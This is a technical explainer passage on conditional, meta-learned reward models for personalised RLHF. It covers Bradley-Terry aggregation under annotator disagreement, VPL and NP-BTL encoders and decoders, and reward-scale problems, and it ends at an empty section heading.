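# Meta-learned reward models conditioned on preference comparisons

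## Why a reward model might read a person's earlier choices

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns one number, which is higher when people are likely to prefer the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting a language model's behaviour to what people want. Annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then use its scores to train the language model, because training produces too many responses for people to judge each one.

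A reward model is normally trained on pooled comparisons from all annotators, so it gives a response the same score whoever asked for it. A conditional reward model first reads a small set of comparisons from one person, or from one standard such as "prefer the more honest answer", and then scores new responses according to that person's preferences or that standard. It is trained on many people's comparisons so that it needs only a handful from someone new. The main argument for this approach is based on how an ordinary reward model handles disagreement between annotators.

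### The Bradley–Terry model

Ordinary reward models turn scores into predicted choices with a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of response A. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, because only differences matter. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), summed over the data.

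The rule allows for inconsistent choices. If A scores 1 higher than B, it still predicts that B will win 27 times in 100. But it uses the same scores for everyone, so a single fit treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking, as *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out.

### One reward for people who disagree

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem of fitting one reward to everyone with an example in which some users want detailed answers and others want brief ones. If the two groups are equal in size and perfectly consistent, and d is the reward of the detailed answer minus that of the brief one, the average loss is −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d). This loss is lowest at d = 0, so the best fit gives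 both answers the same reward, predicts 0.5 for everyone and is right half the time, however much data of the same kind is added.

*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) built this situation from UltraFeedback, a collection of language-model responses scored for several qualities. Half of the simulated users (rules that stand in for people) always chose the more helpful response and half the more honest one, and the dataset kept only pairs on which the two rules disagree. A shared Bradley–Terry reward averaged 50% accuracy, as any shared reward must when users split evenly on every pair. The paper also tested a synthetic case in which the options are numbers from 0 to 1, and two equal groups agree about the lower half of the range but have opposite preferences in the upper half. The shared reward was flat over the upper half and predicted about 75% of choices.

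Suppose 70% of users prefer the detailed answer and 30% the brief one. The best-fitting model predicts a 0.7 probability that a user prefers the detailed answer, which requires a reward difference of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. It therefore ranks the detailed answer higher for everyone. Its accuracy on pooled test data is 70%, but all the errors fall on the users who prefer the brief answer, and its prediction for them is wrong every time.

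Training a language model on these scores makes the imbalance worse. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised form of this training, in which a response's final probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β controls how strongly training favours high scores. If β = 5 and two answers start out equally likely, a 70/30 split of opinion makes the majority's answer (7/3)⁵, or about 69, times as likely as the other, which is roughly a 99/1 split of output.

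With three or more responses, a Bradley–Terry reward model need not follow the majority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model, including the annotator's identity. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit aggregates over hidden context by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

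A five-person example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows how a shared reward can go against the majority's preference. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. If a colour gets one point each time it ranks above another colour on someone's list, red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. A shared reward therefore ranks red first, although three of the five people like blue best.

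At the best fit, no small change in one response's reward can lower the loss, which is true exactly when the response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Predicted win rate rises with reward, so the rewards must rank responses in the same order as the actual win rates. This proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, pairs are drawn evenly and each response's reward can be set independently. Real networks share parameters across responses, and Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases where this sharing alone leads the fit to rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

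A shared reward can still be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response, then under a mild further condition the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility. Borda count also tends to pick compromises, which may be reasonable for a system that must give everyone the same answer, though critics complain that the compromises are bland. Problems arise when people's differences are tied to particular responses.

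Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Suppose 80% are, and that information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, is worth −1 unit to each of them because it annoys them, and 10 units to each of the other students. The information is worth 1.2 units per student on average, but the reward model learns to give it a lower score because four in five students prefer to do without it. A different aggregation rule could give the grant information a higher score, but where users want opposite things, any rule that produces a single ranking will be wrong for some of them.

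### Measuring disagreement without resolving it

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the probability that A beats B is Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another, it outputs probabilities over a fixed list of possible scores. A response that some people love and others hate should get a wide distribution.

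From these spreads they computed r², the share of all variation in scores that the responses themselves account for. They tried it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The mean-and-variance version gave an r² of 0.89 when trained on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two together, although the data didn't indicate that there were two criteria. The spreads also helped on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its spread in the fixed-list version cut this to 13.4%, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points.

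None of this helps a particular user, because the network still receives only the prompt and the response and so gives everyone the same spread. In the case of detail against brevity, the spread can show that both answers are controversial, but their means are equal, so the prediction for any one person stays at 0.5. Poddar and colleagues and Kobalczyk and colleagues both start from this objection.

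Even the amount of disagreement is hard to infer from anonymous data. If a population picks A half the time, everyone may be indifferent, or half may firmly want A and half firmly want B. With one comparison from each person, the two populations produce identical records, as Halpern and colleagues explain. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who made each choice, no estimator in a broad class can consistently recover how much reward differences vary across users. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) finds a similar limit: anonymous choices reveal which way the population leans but not finer distinctions about the disagreement. A low r² therefore suggests some kind of hidden context, but it could also reflect plain inconsistency.

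Asking everyone the same question twice separates indifferent people, who will contradict themselves half the time, from members of firm camps, who will not. Halpern and colleagues report that for simple linear models, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of types in the population. The dataset therefore needs to record which comparisons came from the same person. Many datasets contain few comparisons per person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* cites one from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

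### A user as a task

Once comparisons come grouped by user, predicting a new user's choices becomes a problem of a familiar type. Meta-learning is training over many small tasks so that a network can learn a new task from a few examples. A task in this setting is usually one user. Each user's comparisons split into two sets. The context comparisons are the ones the model reads before it scores anything, and the target comparisons are others from the same user, which it must predict. With C for the context comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

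P(A ≻ B | C) = σ(r(A | C) − r(B | C)).

The formula is the same as before, except that the reward now depends on C. Two users with different histories can therefore get different rewards for the same response, and the model can favor detail for one group and brevity for the other instead of scoring the two equally. The network learns across users how to map a set of choices to a scoring function. This mapping isn't guaranteed to be useful. If a user's earlier choices carry no information about the later ones, the network can do no better than use the population's average.

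Several models in this field have designs adapted from the neural process, a meta-learned network that maps a set of observed examples directly to predictions for new inputs. Two 2018 papers introduced the neural process, which is easiest to understand through curve fitting.

*Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict a curve from a few of its points. The training curves are smooth and random, and all come from one source. For each curve, the network receives a random selection of points as context, each with a position x and a height y, and predicts the heights at target positions. An encoder turns each context point into a list of 128 numbers, and the network averages these lists into one. A decoder takes this average and a target x and returns a predicted height and a variance that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. After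 training, the weights stay fixed. Given, for example, five points on a new curve from the same source, the network predicts the heights at other positions in one pass.

Averaging makes the output permutation invariant, meaning that the order of the context points doesn't affect it, and allows any number of points. In the curve experiment, the predictions were usable with 5 points and better with 50, and their variance shrank as points were added. They were still less smooth than those of a Gaussian process, the classical statistical method for this task, that had the correct settings from the start. Running time grows in proportion to the number of points, while a Gaussian process's grows with the cube. Unlike a Gaussian process, however, the method doesn't guarantee that predictions from different sets of points are consistent with one set of prior beliefs. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*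 (2020) also notes that other few-shot methods often beat conditional neural processes.

*Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) added a random element. The averaged list now sets a probability distribution over a vector z, and each draw of z gives one complete curve. The sampled curves differ widely after one context point and nearly coincide with the true curve after 100.

With preferences, a user takes the place of the curve, comparisons take the place of the points, and a candidate response takes the place of the new x. The preference case differs in one way, which is that a point gives the curve's height directly, while a comparison shows only which of two responses the person chose and not the reward of either. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore has to convert the decoder's rewards into choice probabilities before training can compare them with the person's choices.

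### Where the idea came from

Few-shot learning of rewards from comparisons appeared first in robotics. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained a reward model on ten manipulation tasks, then adapted it to new ones with about a twentieth of the comparisons an earlier method needed. Their tasks differed in the job to be done, such as opening a door, rather than in who gave the feedback. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, brought the approach to language models by treating groups of people as tasks, and predicted how demographic groups and countries would answer survey questions. Reward models that learn from one user's pairwise choices followed in 2024, with Variational Preference Learning (VPL) from Poddar and colleagues in August and NP-BTL, a neural-process model from Kobalczyk and colleagues, in December.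 Researchers still build on VPL, and *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) aims to fix a failure in its training.

These methods differ most in how a user's comparisons get into the model. VPL and NP-BTL use an encoder to compress the comparisons into a user representation (a vector, or a distribution over vectors), which the scoring part of the network takes as an extra input. The comparisons can also go in the prompt of a language model that acts as the reward model, alongside the response it has to score. Or they can be used as training data to update some of the model's weights for that user, as Hejna and Sadigh did for each new robot task.

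## Encoding a set of comparisons

The user representation z has the same size however many comparisons it summarises. NP-BTL and VPL both first use a language model to turn each prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network then encodes each comparison, a pooling step combines the encodings, and a final network or layer produces z from the result.

### From text to pair encodings

Kobalczyk and colleagues run each prompt and one of its responses through Llama-3-8B and keep the last layer's state at the final token (a word or part of a word). This list of 4,096 numbers is the text's embedding. They freeze the language model's weights, so they can compute each embedding once and store it. VPL's encoder also uses embeddings from a frozen model, either GPT-2 or Llama-2-7B. Poddar and colleagues tried two other ways of extracting an embedding and found that the final token's state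 worked best.

Freezing the embedding model saves a lot of computation, but the encoder can then use only features that the embeddings already contain. If an embedding contained no information about a response's length, no encoder built on it could detect a preference for shorter responses.

NP-BTL joins the two embeddings from each comparison into a list of 8,192 numbers, with the chosen response first. The order is the only record of which response the user chose. If an embedding were just a word count, choosing a 50-word answer over a 200-word one would give (50, 200), and the opposite choice would give (200, 50). An encoder that ignored order, for instance by adding the two numbers, would produce 250 both times and couldn't distinguish a user who likes brevity from one who likes detail.

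NP-BTL then multiplies the joined list by a matrix that reduces it to 256 numbers. The matrix has about 2.1 million weights, which are the same for every comparison from every user.

Another option is to subtract the rejected embedding from the chosen one, as *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) suggests for a version of VPL. In the word-count example, the two opposite choices become −150 and +150. Subtraction halves the input size and guarantees that reversing a choice reverses its sign, but it discards whatever the responses have in common. Choosing 50 words over 200 gives the same −150 as choosing 850 over 1,000, although the first user may want a short answer and the second a thorough one that isn't tedious. Joining the embeddings keeps this distinction, and a network given the joined list can still learn to subtract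 by giving the two halves opposite weights.

### Means, sums and attention

The order of the comparisons should make no difference, because these models assume that each user has one fixed reward function. A language model given the comparisons in its prompt may still produce different results if they are reordered. The assumption of a fixed reward function is wrong for a user whose tastes have changed, and that user's recent choices should count for more. A designer could handle this by adding each comparison's date to its encoding, which would preserve the timing without making the result depend on the order of the list.

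NP-BTL gets permutation invariance from Deep Sets, an architecture that Zaheer and colleagues introduced in 2017. For N context comparisons, the formula in the main text is

z = h₂( (1/N) Σⱼ h₁(chosenⱼ, rejectedⱼ) ).

The network h₁ encodes each pair separately, and h₂ maps the average of these encodings to z. As in the conditional neural process, averaging discards the order of the comparisons. The chosen and rejected responses still occupy different input positions in h₁, so the model can distinguish a choice from its reverse.

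If three comparisons have the encodings (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), their sum is (3, 3) and their mean is (1, 1), in any order. Entering each comparison twice changes the sum to (6, 6) but leaves the mean at (1, 1). A single comparison with the encoding (1, 1) would also give this mean. With mean pooling, h₂ therefore gets no information about the number of comparisons. Ignoring literal copies is reasonable because they add no evidence about the user. Three new choices with the same encodings do add evidence and should make predictions more confident, but they also leave the mean unchanged.

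A sum can preserve the number of comparisons, N. If h₁ always sets one of its outputs to 1, that coordinate of the sum equals N, and h₂ can divide the other coordinates by it to recover the mean. A sum also works for users who have made no comparisons, since the empty sum is a list of zeros and gives them all the same default z. A mean would require dividing by zero, so the designer would have to add a special rule. However, the magnitude of a sum grows with N. NP-BTL trains on between 0 and 10 context comparisons. Thirty similar ones would give h₂ an input about three times as large as any in training, and a neural network's behaviour on such inputs is hard to predict.

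The formula in the main text isn't the one behind the paper's language results. In an appendix, Kobalczyk and colleagues give the encoder for the UltraFeedback experiments as

z = h₂( Σⱼ MultiHeadAttn( Wᵀ[eⱼ(chosen) ‖ eⱼ(rejected)] ) ).

Here e is an embedding, ‖ means joining end to end, and W is the matrix that reduces 8,192 numbers to 256. The model now applies self-attention to the encodings, then sums them instead of averaging. Self-attention replaces each comparison's encoding with a mixture of information from all the user's comparisons, weighted by how well the encodings match. Choosing a short answer can therefore be encoded differently for a user who otherwise picks long ones. The layer has eight heads, which compute separate mixtures in parallel.

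Self-attention preserves permutation invariance as long as the model receives no positional information. The sum still depends on the number of comparisons. If every comparison appears twice, the two copies split the attention weight that one had before, so each weighted average stays the same and the sum doubles.

The paper's synthetic experiment uses a plain Deep Set without attention, and its options are numbers from 0 to 1. Kobalczyk and colleagues don't report comparing means with sums, or attention with no attention, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures which of these choices matters. Encoding reduces ten UltraFeedback comparisons from 81,920 numbers to 256.

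### A vector or a distribution

VPL encodes each pair with a two-layer network and then applies self-attention across the pairs. It outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of z, which define a Gaussian distribution over user representations. During training, the model samples one z from this distribution and passes it to the decoder. In the language experiments, z has 512 coordinates with GPT-2 and 1,024 with Llama-2-7B.

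A distribution can represent uncertainty about what a user prefers. Suppose someone's comparisons leave an 80% chance that they prefer brief answers and a 20% chance that they prefer detailed ones. Let the brief answer's reward be 3 higher than the detailed answer's if they prefer brief answers, and 3 lower if they prefer detailed ones. Averaging the two predictions gives a probability of 0.77 that this person will choose the brief answer. NP-BTL can give the same probability with a single vector if its decoder outputs a reward difference of about 1.2.

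The single vector does worse when predictions depend on each other. Suppose the same person chooses between a brief and a detailed answer to each of two new prompts. Both choices depend on the same unknown taste, so the probability that they choose the brief answer twice is about 0.73. A model with one fixed z treats the choices as independent, so it multiplies the probability of each choice, 0.77 × 0.77, and gets about 0.6. Separate draws of z avoid this error because each draw gives a complete reward function for one possible user.

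The distribution is therefore most useful when a system must choose its next question. Poddar and colleagues describe a simulated robot task in which the distribution stayed wide after questions that all users answered alike. They used the encoder's uncertainty to choose more informative questions. A single vector may work just as well for predicting one choice at a time, which is how researchers usually test these models.

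It's also unclear how reliably VPL's variance measures uncertainty. Variational training normally includes a penalty that keeps the distribution close to a standard one. Poddar and colleagues weighted this penalty at 0.0001 on Pets, a small synthetic dataset about favourite animals, and at zero on UltraFeedback. Random variation in z tends to make predictions worse, so without the penalty the encoder can lower its loss by shrinking the variance. A narrow distribution then doesn't show that the comparisons were enough to identify the user.

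Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, adapted VPL for a benchmark of real users. They set the variance to zero at test time, so each prediction came from a single vector and their results don't show whether the distribution helps. Researchers are still developing the probabilistic approach. The federated model of 2026 outputs a Gaussian, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers preferences from a reference set of each user's comparisons.

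### Fixed and variable numbers of comparisons

VPL's encoder can take any number of comparisons, because self-attention accepts a list of any length. Kobalczyk and colleagues present their model as a generalisation of VPL, which they describe as conditioned on a fixed number of comparisons. That description is accurate for the UltraFeedback dataset with two simulated user types, where VPL always received eight comparisons. With four user types, Poddar and colleagues drew a random number from two to eight for each example, and on Pets they drew from one to four. Ryan and colleagues later ran VPL with 5, 10 and 15 comparisons.

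NP-BTL has a practical advantage for users who have made no comparisons, because its training includes that case. On the synthetic task, its accuracy with an empty context was 75.2%, about the same as the shared reward's. VPL's language experiments always supplied at least one comparison, so they don't show how VPL would perform for a user with none.

An encoder that accepts any number of comparisons won't necessarily make good use of them. NP-BTL was trained on at most ten, and its reported results also stop at ten, but a daily chatbot user could supply hundreds. The formula can take them all, but the experiments give no reason to expect accuracy to keep rising, particularly since the sum grows as comparisons are added.

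### What a fixed-size summary can lose

With only two types of simulated user, z needs to carry very little information. Both papers plot their user representations in two dimensions, and each type forms a separate cluster. NP-BTL's clusters became clearer with more comparisons. When Kobalczyk and colleagues added users who cared about truthfulness, that group was harder to separate from the honesty group, probably because the two standards often favour the same response.

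Real users could differ in many more ways, and a pooled summary may not capture them all. Summing the encodings can give different users the same summary. Suppose one user's comparisons have the encodings (2, 0) and (0, 2), while another's are (1, 1) and (1, 1). Both sums are (2, 2), so h₂ receives the same input for both users and outputs the same z. Appending the squares of the numbers to each encoding fixes this case, because the squares sum to (4, 4) for the first user and (2, 2) for the second.

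The main theorem in Deep Sets is that this kind of repair is always possible if the set's elements come from a countable collection (one that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). Every permutation-invariant function of such a set has the form ρ(Σ φ(x)) for some functions φ and ρ, so in principle adding up separate encodings loses nothing. This holds for sums but not for means, which can't represent a function that depends on the number of elements.

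Wagstaff and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* that the general construction behind this guarantee can require highly discontinuous functions, where a tiny change in the input causes a large jump in the output. Neural networks compute continuous functions, so they can't reproduce such jumps. They also proved that φ needs at least M outputs to represent every continuous function on sets of up to M real numbers, and that M are enough.

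M outputs suffice because the sums of the first M powers identify any set of M numbers. For example, if two numbers add up to 5 and their squares add up to 13, their product must be (5² − 13)/2 = 6, so the numbers are 2 and 3. With fewer than M outputs, there is always some continuous function that the model can't represent, and the paper notes that such functions needn't be strange or hard to specify. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) shows that this limit also applies to approximation, and recommends choosing the encoding's width according to the size of the sets.

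NP-BTL's width of 256 is far above its maximum of ten comparisons, but the theorem is about sets of single numbers, and each comparison is a long list of numbers. Results for such inputs are less settled. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) cites a proof that some functions require a width growing exponentially with both the number of elements and the length of each. It also describes a later analysis that covers inputs with several features and avoids this exponential growth.

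These are worst-case results about representing every possible function, but a reward model needs to represent only the aspects of a user's choices that help predict other choices. The theorems show that a fixed width can be too small, but not whether 256 is too small for people's preferences, and none of the language experiments described so far measures that.

### Consulting the individual comparisons

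Even a wide summary has a practical weakness because the encoder has to produce it without access to the response the model will score. A user might want brief answers about cooking and detailed answers about tax. If z is a single vector, it has to encode both preferences, and the decoder has to select the one that applies.

Kim and colleagues, in *Attentive Neural Processes* (2019), identified the same problem in curve fitting. Neural processes often made predictions that missed even the context points they were given. Kim and colleagues hypothesized that averaging creates a bottleneck because it gives every point equal weight, which makes it hard for the decoder to learn which points matter for a particular target. They proposed using cross-attention to weight the context points separately for each target position, so that each target has its own summary. The attentive versions were noticeably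 more accurate at the context points, and reordering those points still did not change the predictions.

The same mechanism would be easy to add to a reward model. Suppose a cooking comparison has the encoding (2, 0), a tax comparison has the encoding (0, 2), and the response to be scored is about cooking. The model scores how well each comparison matches the response, and these scores might be 2 and 0. Softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the summary is about (1.76, 0.24). For a response about tax, the weights would be reversed and the summary would be about (0.24, 1.76), whereas a plain mean would give (1, 1) for both responses.

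Self-attention in NP-BTL and VPL, by contrast, lets comparisons influence one another's encodings, but the same z is still used for every response. *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* (2026) makes a similar distinction between types of neural process. In the conditional neural process, context points don't interact, and the prediction uses them only through their average. Cross-attention lets each target weight the points differently, but the points still don't interact. Transformer neural processes allow both interaction and target-specific weighting by applying self-attention to the context points before each target attends to them.

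Evidence from outside preference learning suggests that target-specific summaries can help. *Learning Objective-Specific Active Learning Strategies with Attentive Neural Processes* (2023) trained an attentive model to choose which data points to label. Replacing the target-specific summary with a single shared one reduced performance because the model underfitted. Attentive neural processes still underfit their context, though less than versions without attention, according to the survey *The Neural Process Family* (2022).

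For their 2025 benchmark, Ryan and colleagues adapted Group Preference Optimization (GPO), a 2023 method by Zhao, Dang and Grover, into a preference model for choices between two responses. A small transformer takes the embedded context comparisons with their outcomes, along with the target comparisons, and predicts the target outcomes. It has no positional encodings, so the order of the context comparisons doesn't matter. Each prediction can use individual context comparisons instead of a single z.

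This adaptation takes both candidate responses as input and predicts which one the user prefers. It isn't quite a reward model, because it doesn't score each response separately, so its predictions needn't agree with any ranking. For example, it could predict that the user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An attentive version of NP-BTL could avoid this by attending to the comparisons separately for each response and then assigning that response a reward.

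GPO's results in the benchmark don't show a clear benefit from attending to individual comparisons instead of pooling them. Ryan and colleagues tested GPO and VPL in four settings, and VPL was more accurate in three. On PRISM, a collection of conversations with users from many countries, VPL scored 58.2% and GPO 56.5% when both used an 8-billion-parameter language model. But VPL's decoder fine-tunes its language model, while GPO works from fixed embeddings, so the gap may be unrelated to pooling. A fair test of pooling would keep everything else the same.

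### The cost of reading comparisons

A pooled encoder takes little compute to run. Kobalczyk and colleagues give the time to score one response as O(N·f_enc + f_dec), where N is the number of comparisons, f_enc is the time to encode one comparison, and f_dec is the time for one pass through the decoder, so only the encoding term grows with N. The formula leaves out the self-attention layer, whose work grows with the square of N because each comparison attends to every other. With ten comparisons, that means 100 small calculations per head, a trivial amount next to running a language model on twenty prompt-and-response texts to get their embeddings.

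The encoder also needs to run only once for each user's set of comparisons. The system can store the 256 numbers in z and reuse them for every new response until the user makes another comparison. With cross-attention, it has to keep all the individual encodings and use them again for each new response. For N comparisons and M targets, *The Neural Process Family* gives the complexity of attention as O(N(N + M)). Ten comparisons and 1,000 candidate responses require about 10,000 small calculations, which is still manageable. The difference becomes important only for users with very long histories, but one short summary is also likely to leave out the most for those users.

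## Scoring a candidate response and steering a language model

The decoder takes z and a candidate response and returns a reward. A developer can use the reward to choose among responses a language model has already written, or to train one to write differently for each user. Training is harder, partly because comparisons don't determine how large each user's rewards should be.

### From z to a preference probability

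Kobalczyk and colleagues give NP-BTL's decoder the same frozen Llama-3-8B embeddings as its encoder. A small network reduces the candidate response's embedding to 256 numbers. The decoder joins them to the 256 numbers of z and passes all 512 through another small network, which returns the reward:

r(A | C) = MLP₂( [MLP₁(e_A) ‖ z] ).

Here e_A is the embedding of response A, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain network with a few layers. To compare two responses, the model runs the decoder once for each, with the same z, and applies the logistic function σ to the difference between the two scores. If A scores 1.7 and B scores 0.5, the predicted probability that this user prefers A is σ(1.2), or about 0.77.

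Scoring each response separately saves computation. Ranking 1,000 candidates takes 1,000 decoder passes, while a model that reads two responses at a time would need 499,500 to cover every pair.

VPL's decoder also joins z to a response's embedding and passes both through a small network, but VPL fine-tunes the language model that produces this embedding. It does so with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. VPL's decoder can therefore learn to extract new features from the text.

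### Why the response and z must interact

A decoder can receive z and still make the same prediction for everyone. Suppose the reward were the sum of a term for the response and a term for the user, f(A) + g(z). The Bradley–Terry model would then give

P(A ≻ B | C) = σ( f(A) + g(z) − f(B) − g(z) ) = σ( f(A) − f(B) ).

The user's term cancels because both responses go to the same user. The encoder would also learn nothing, since changing z wouldn't change the loss.

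Suppose a brief answer has f = 1 and a detailed one has f = 1.5, and g is 4 for a user who likes detail and −2 for a user who likes brevity. The first user's rewards are 5 for the brief answer and 5.5 for the detailed one. The second user's are −1 and −0.5. The difference is 0.5 in both cases, so the model predicts that each user will choose the detailed answer with probability 0.62.

Multiplying a user variable by a response variable avoids the problem. Let d be 1 for the detailed answer and 0 for the brief one, and let z be 1 for the user who likes detail and −1 for the other. If the reward is 2zd, the detailed answer gets 2 for the first user and −2 for the second, while the brief answer gets 0 for both. The first user then chooses the detailed answer with probability 0.88, and the second with probability 0.12.

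NP-BTL has no explicit multiplication, so the interaction has to come from the network that follows the joining step. If that network were a single linear layer, it would compute a weighted sum of the response's numbers plus a weighted sum of z's numbers, which is the additive form again. Making MLP₁ more powerful wouldn't help, because it processes the response before z arrives. MLP₂ needs a nonlinear step, and two hidden units are enough for this example:

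r = 4·max(0, d + z) − 2·max(0, d).

For the user who likes detail, the detailed answer scores 6 and the brief one 4. For the user who likes brevity, the detailed answer scores −2 and the brief one 0. The detailed answer's score minus the brief one's is therefore 2 for the first user and −2 for the second, the same as with multiplication. NP-BTL uses GELU, a smooth version of max(0, t), which can produce interactions in the same way.

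*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a decoder with explicit multiplication, which maps z to a scale and a shift for each number in the response's embedding, then multiplies by the scale and adds the shift. This is feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, which Perez and colleagues introduced in 2017 for answering questions about images. Even if only a linear layer follows, the scale lets the same feature raise one user's reward and lower another's, but the shift would then cancel like g(z).

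The paper tested this decoder on UltraFeedback comparisons from four types of simulated user. Adding it to a model whose z carried no information about the user left accuracy at about 57%, since no decoder can recover information that the encoder has lost. When z was informative, accuracy on clean data was almost the same with modulation (62.21%) as without it (62.14%). The benefit was clearer after the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices. With these reversals, accuracy on a smaller language model was 61.4% with modulation and 58.1% without.

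### Rewards of different sizes

The cancellation also means that comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding g(z) to a working decoder's output doesn't change its predictions, so one user's rewards might run from 0 to 3 and another's from 100 to 103. Poddar and colleagues give the example of rewards of 100 and 50, which explain a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. Any term that depends only on the prompt and the user is undetermined too, because both responses answer the same prompt.

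Reward differences can also vary in size for reasons unrelated to how much a user cares. For a person who picks brief answers 88% of the time, the best-fitting difference is about 2. If the person always picks them, there is no best-fitting difference, because the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, from 0.13 at a difference of 2 to 0.02 at 4. The size of the difference then depends on when training stops. Someone with a mild but perfectly consistent preference can therefore end up with larger reward differences than someone who cares a great deal but sometimes clicks the wrong answer.

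None of this changes which response ranks best for one user and one prompt, since the order stays the same, but it matters when a single policy has to learn from many users' rewards. A policy is the system that chooses what to do, such as a robot's controller or a language model choosing its next token. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z gave rewards on vastly different scales, which makes it harder to train one policy for everyone because the users with the largest rewards can dominate the updates. The difference in scale also makes it hard to find the situations that users disagree about, because their rewards aren't comparable.

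The size of the rewards also determines how far training moves a language model from its starting point. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies a response's probability by e^(βr), where r is its reward. If β = 1 and two answers start out equally likely, a reward difference of 2 makes the better answer about 7 times as likely as the other. A difference of 20 makes it about 485 million times as likely, so the model would almost never produce the other answer.

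### VPL's remedy and its costs

Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing the raw reward with an average probability of winning. For comparison items B₁ to B_M, the new score is

R(A, z) = (1/M) Σᵢ σ( r(A, z) − r(Bᵢ, z) ).

In the robot tasks, the decoder scores states of a simulated world instead of responses. The comparison set is 1,000 states drawn at random from the training data. Each term is a predicted choice probability, so offsets cancel and every score lies between 0 and 1.

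Suppose two users rank four responses in the same order but their rewards are on different scales, and the model scores each response against the other three.

| | Worst | Third | Second | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user, raw reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First user, average win probability | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Second user, raw reward | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Second user, average win probability | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

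Rescaling removes the offset of 100. The second user's raw rewards cover a range ten times as wide as the first user's, but the rescaled range is only about 1.4 times as wide. The remaining difference reflects how predictable each user's choices are.

Rescaling discards information about strong preferences. A state that beats everything in the comparison set by 10 and one that beats everything by 20 both score almost exactly 1, so training barely favors the better one. The method, VPL-SPO, is named after Self-Play Preference Optimization, an earlier algorithm that compares each item with samples from the current policy. Those samples get better as the policy improves, but VPL's comparison set is fixed, so a good policy may eventually beat nearly all of it.

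Rescaling can also change which sequence of actions is best. Suppose one route passes through states with rewards of 10 and 0, and another through two states with rewards of 4 each. The first route has the higher total reward, 10 against 8. But if each state is scored by its average win probability against a comparison set with rewards of 0 and 2, the totals become about 1.3 and 1.9, and the second route scores higher. Averaged win probabilities favour routes that are fairly good throughout over routes with one excellent state.

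Rescaling adds little computation for a small network, because the 1,000 comparison rewards can be reused for every state scored with the same z. It would add more for a language model. Training never compares a response to one prompt with a response to another, so rewards for different prompts may have different offsets. A fair comparison set would therefore need several responses to each prompt. Poddar and colleagues used rescaling only in the robot tasks. Their language experiments measured which of two responses got the higher reward, and rescaling against a shared comparison set can't change that.

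They also tried simpler methods in a maze task. Dividing each user's rewards by their average performed very badly, which they attribute to biased estimates. One possible problem is that the average can be negative, because the offset is undetermined. For example, rewards of −3 and 1 average −1, so dividing by the average gives 3 and −1, which reverses the ranking. Dividing by the largest reward worked better, but average win probabilities gave the highest success rate. In a task where a robot arm moves a box, dividing by the largest reward did about as well as average win probabilities.

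### VPL's conditioned policies

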